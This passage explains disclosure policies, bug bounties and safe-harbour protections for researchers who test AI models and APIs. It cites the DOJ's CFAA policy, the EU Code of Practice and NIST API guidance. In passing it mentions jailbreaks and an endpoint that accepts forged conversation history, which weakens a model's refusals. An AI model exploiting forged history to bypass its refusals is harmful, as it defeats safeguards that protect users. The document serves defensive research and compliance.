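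A disclosure policy sets out where researchers can report a fault and what they may test. A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a fault. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A company can offer a bounty without a safe harbour, so researchers should check for one before they start testing.

OpenAI asks developers to report both safety and security problems through its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists a page on public vulnerability reporting and a separate bounty for model safety. Separate channels make sense because engineers may be able to fix a missing permission check in an afternoon, while a jailbreak may require new training. But a researcher may not know where to report a fault that belongs in both, such as an endpoint that accepts forged conversation history and so weakens the model's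 refusals.

Anthropic's Defense Access covers independent bug bounty research, so an approved researcher can use Claude to look for faults in software. This approval doesn't by itself give permission to attack Claude's API, and it doesn't replace a safe harbour.

A provider's promise also can't bind a prosecutor, a cloud partner or a customer whose data the researcher exposes. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law at the centre of the Azure case, for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Companies that have signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators meet several conditions, such as not intentionally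 disrupting the service.

Researchers can reduce the risk by testing with two accounts of their own, for instance to check whether one can open the other's files. They can also stop after the first success and give the provider time to fix the fault before publishing, as Gu and colleagues did.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers APIs of every kind in its *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025). It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their APIs, define what a valid request looks like, and check each request against that definition and the caller's permissions. This advice supports allowlists, and engineers need the same inventory to build a complete test matrix. The guidance is voluntary and isn't specific to language models, so each provider must decide how to handle problems such as forged conversation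 history.

The EU's code is also voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, gives examples of safety measures such as filtering inputs and outputs and initially limiting API access to vetted users. The chapter also asks providers to secure the interfaces that can reach unreleased weights and to report serious incidents.

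On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission asks how a provider restricts access to its models, dated results from a test matrix would be much better evidence than a written policy.
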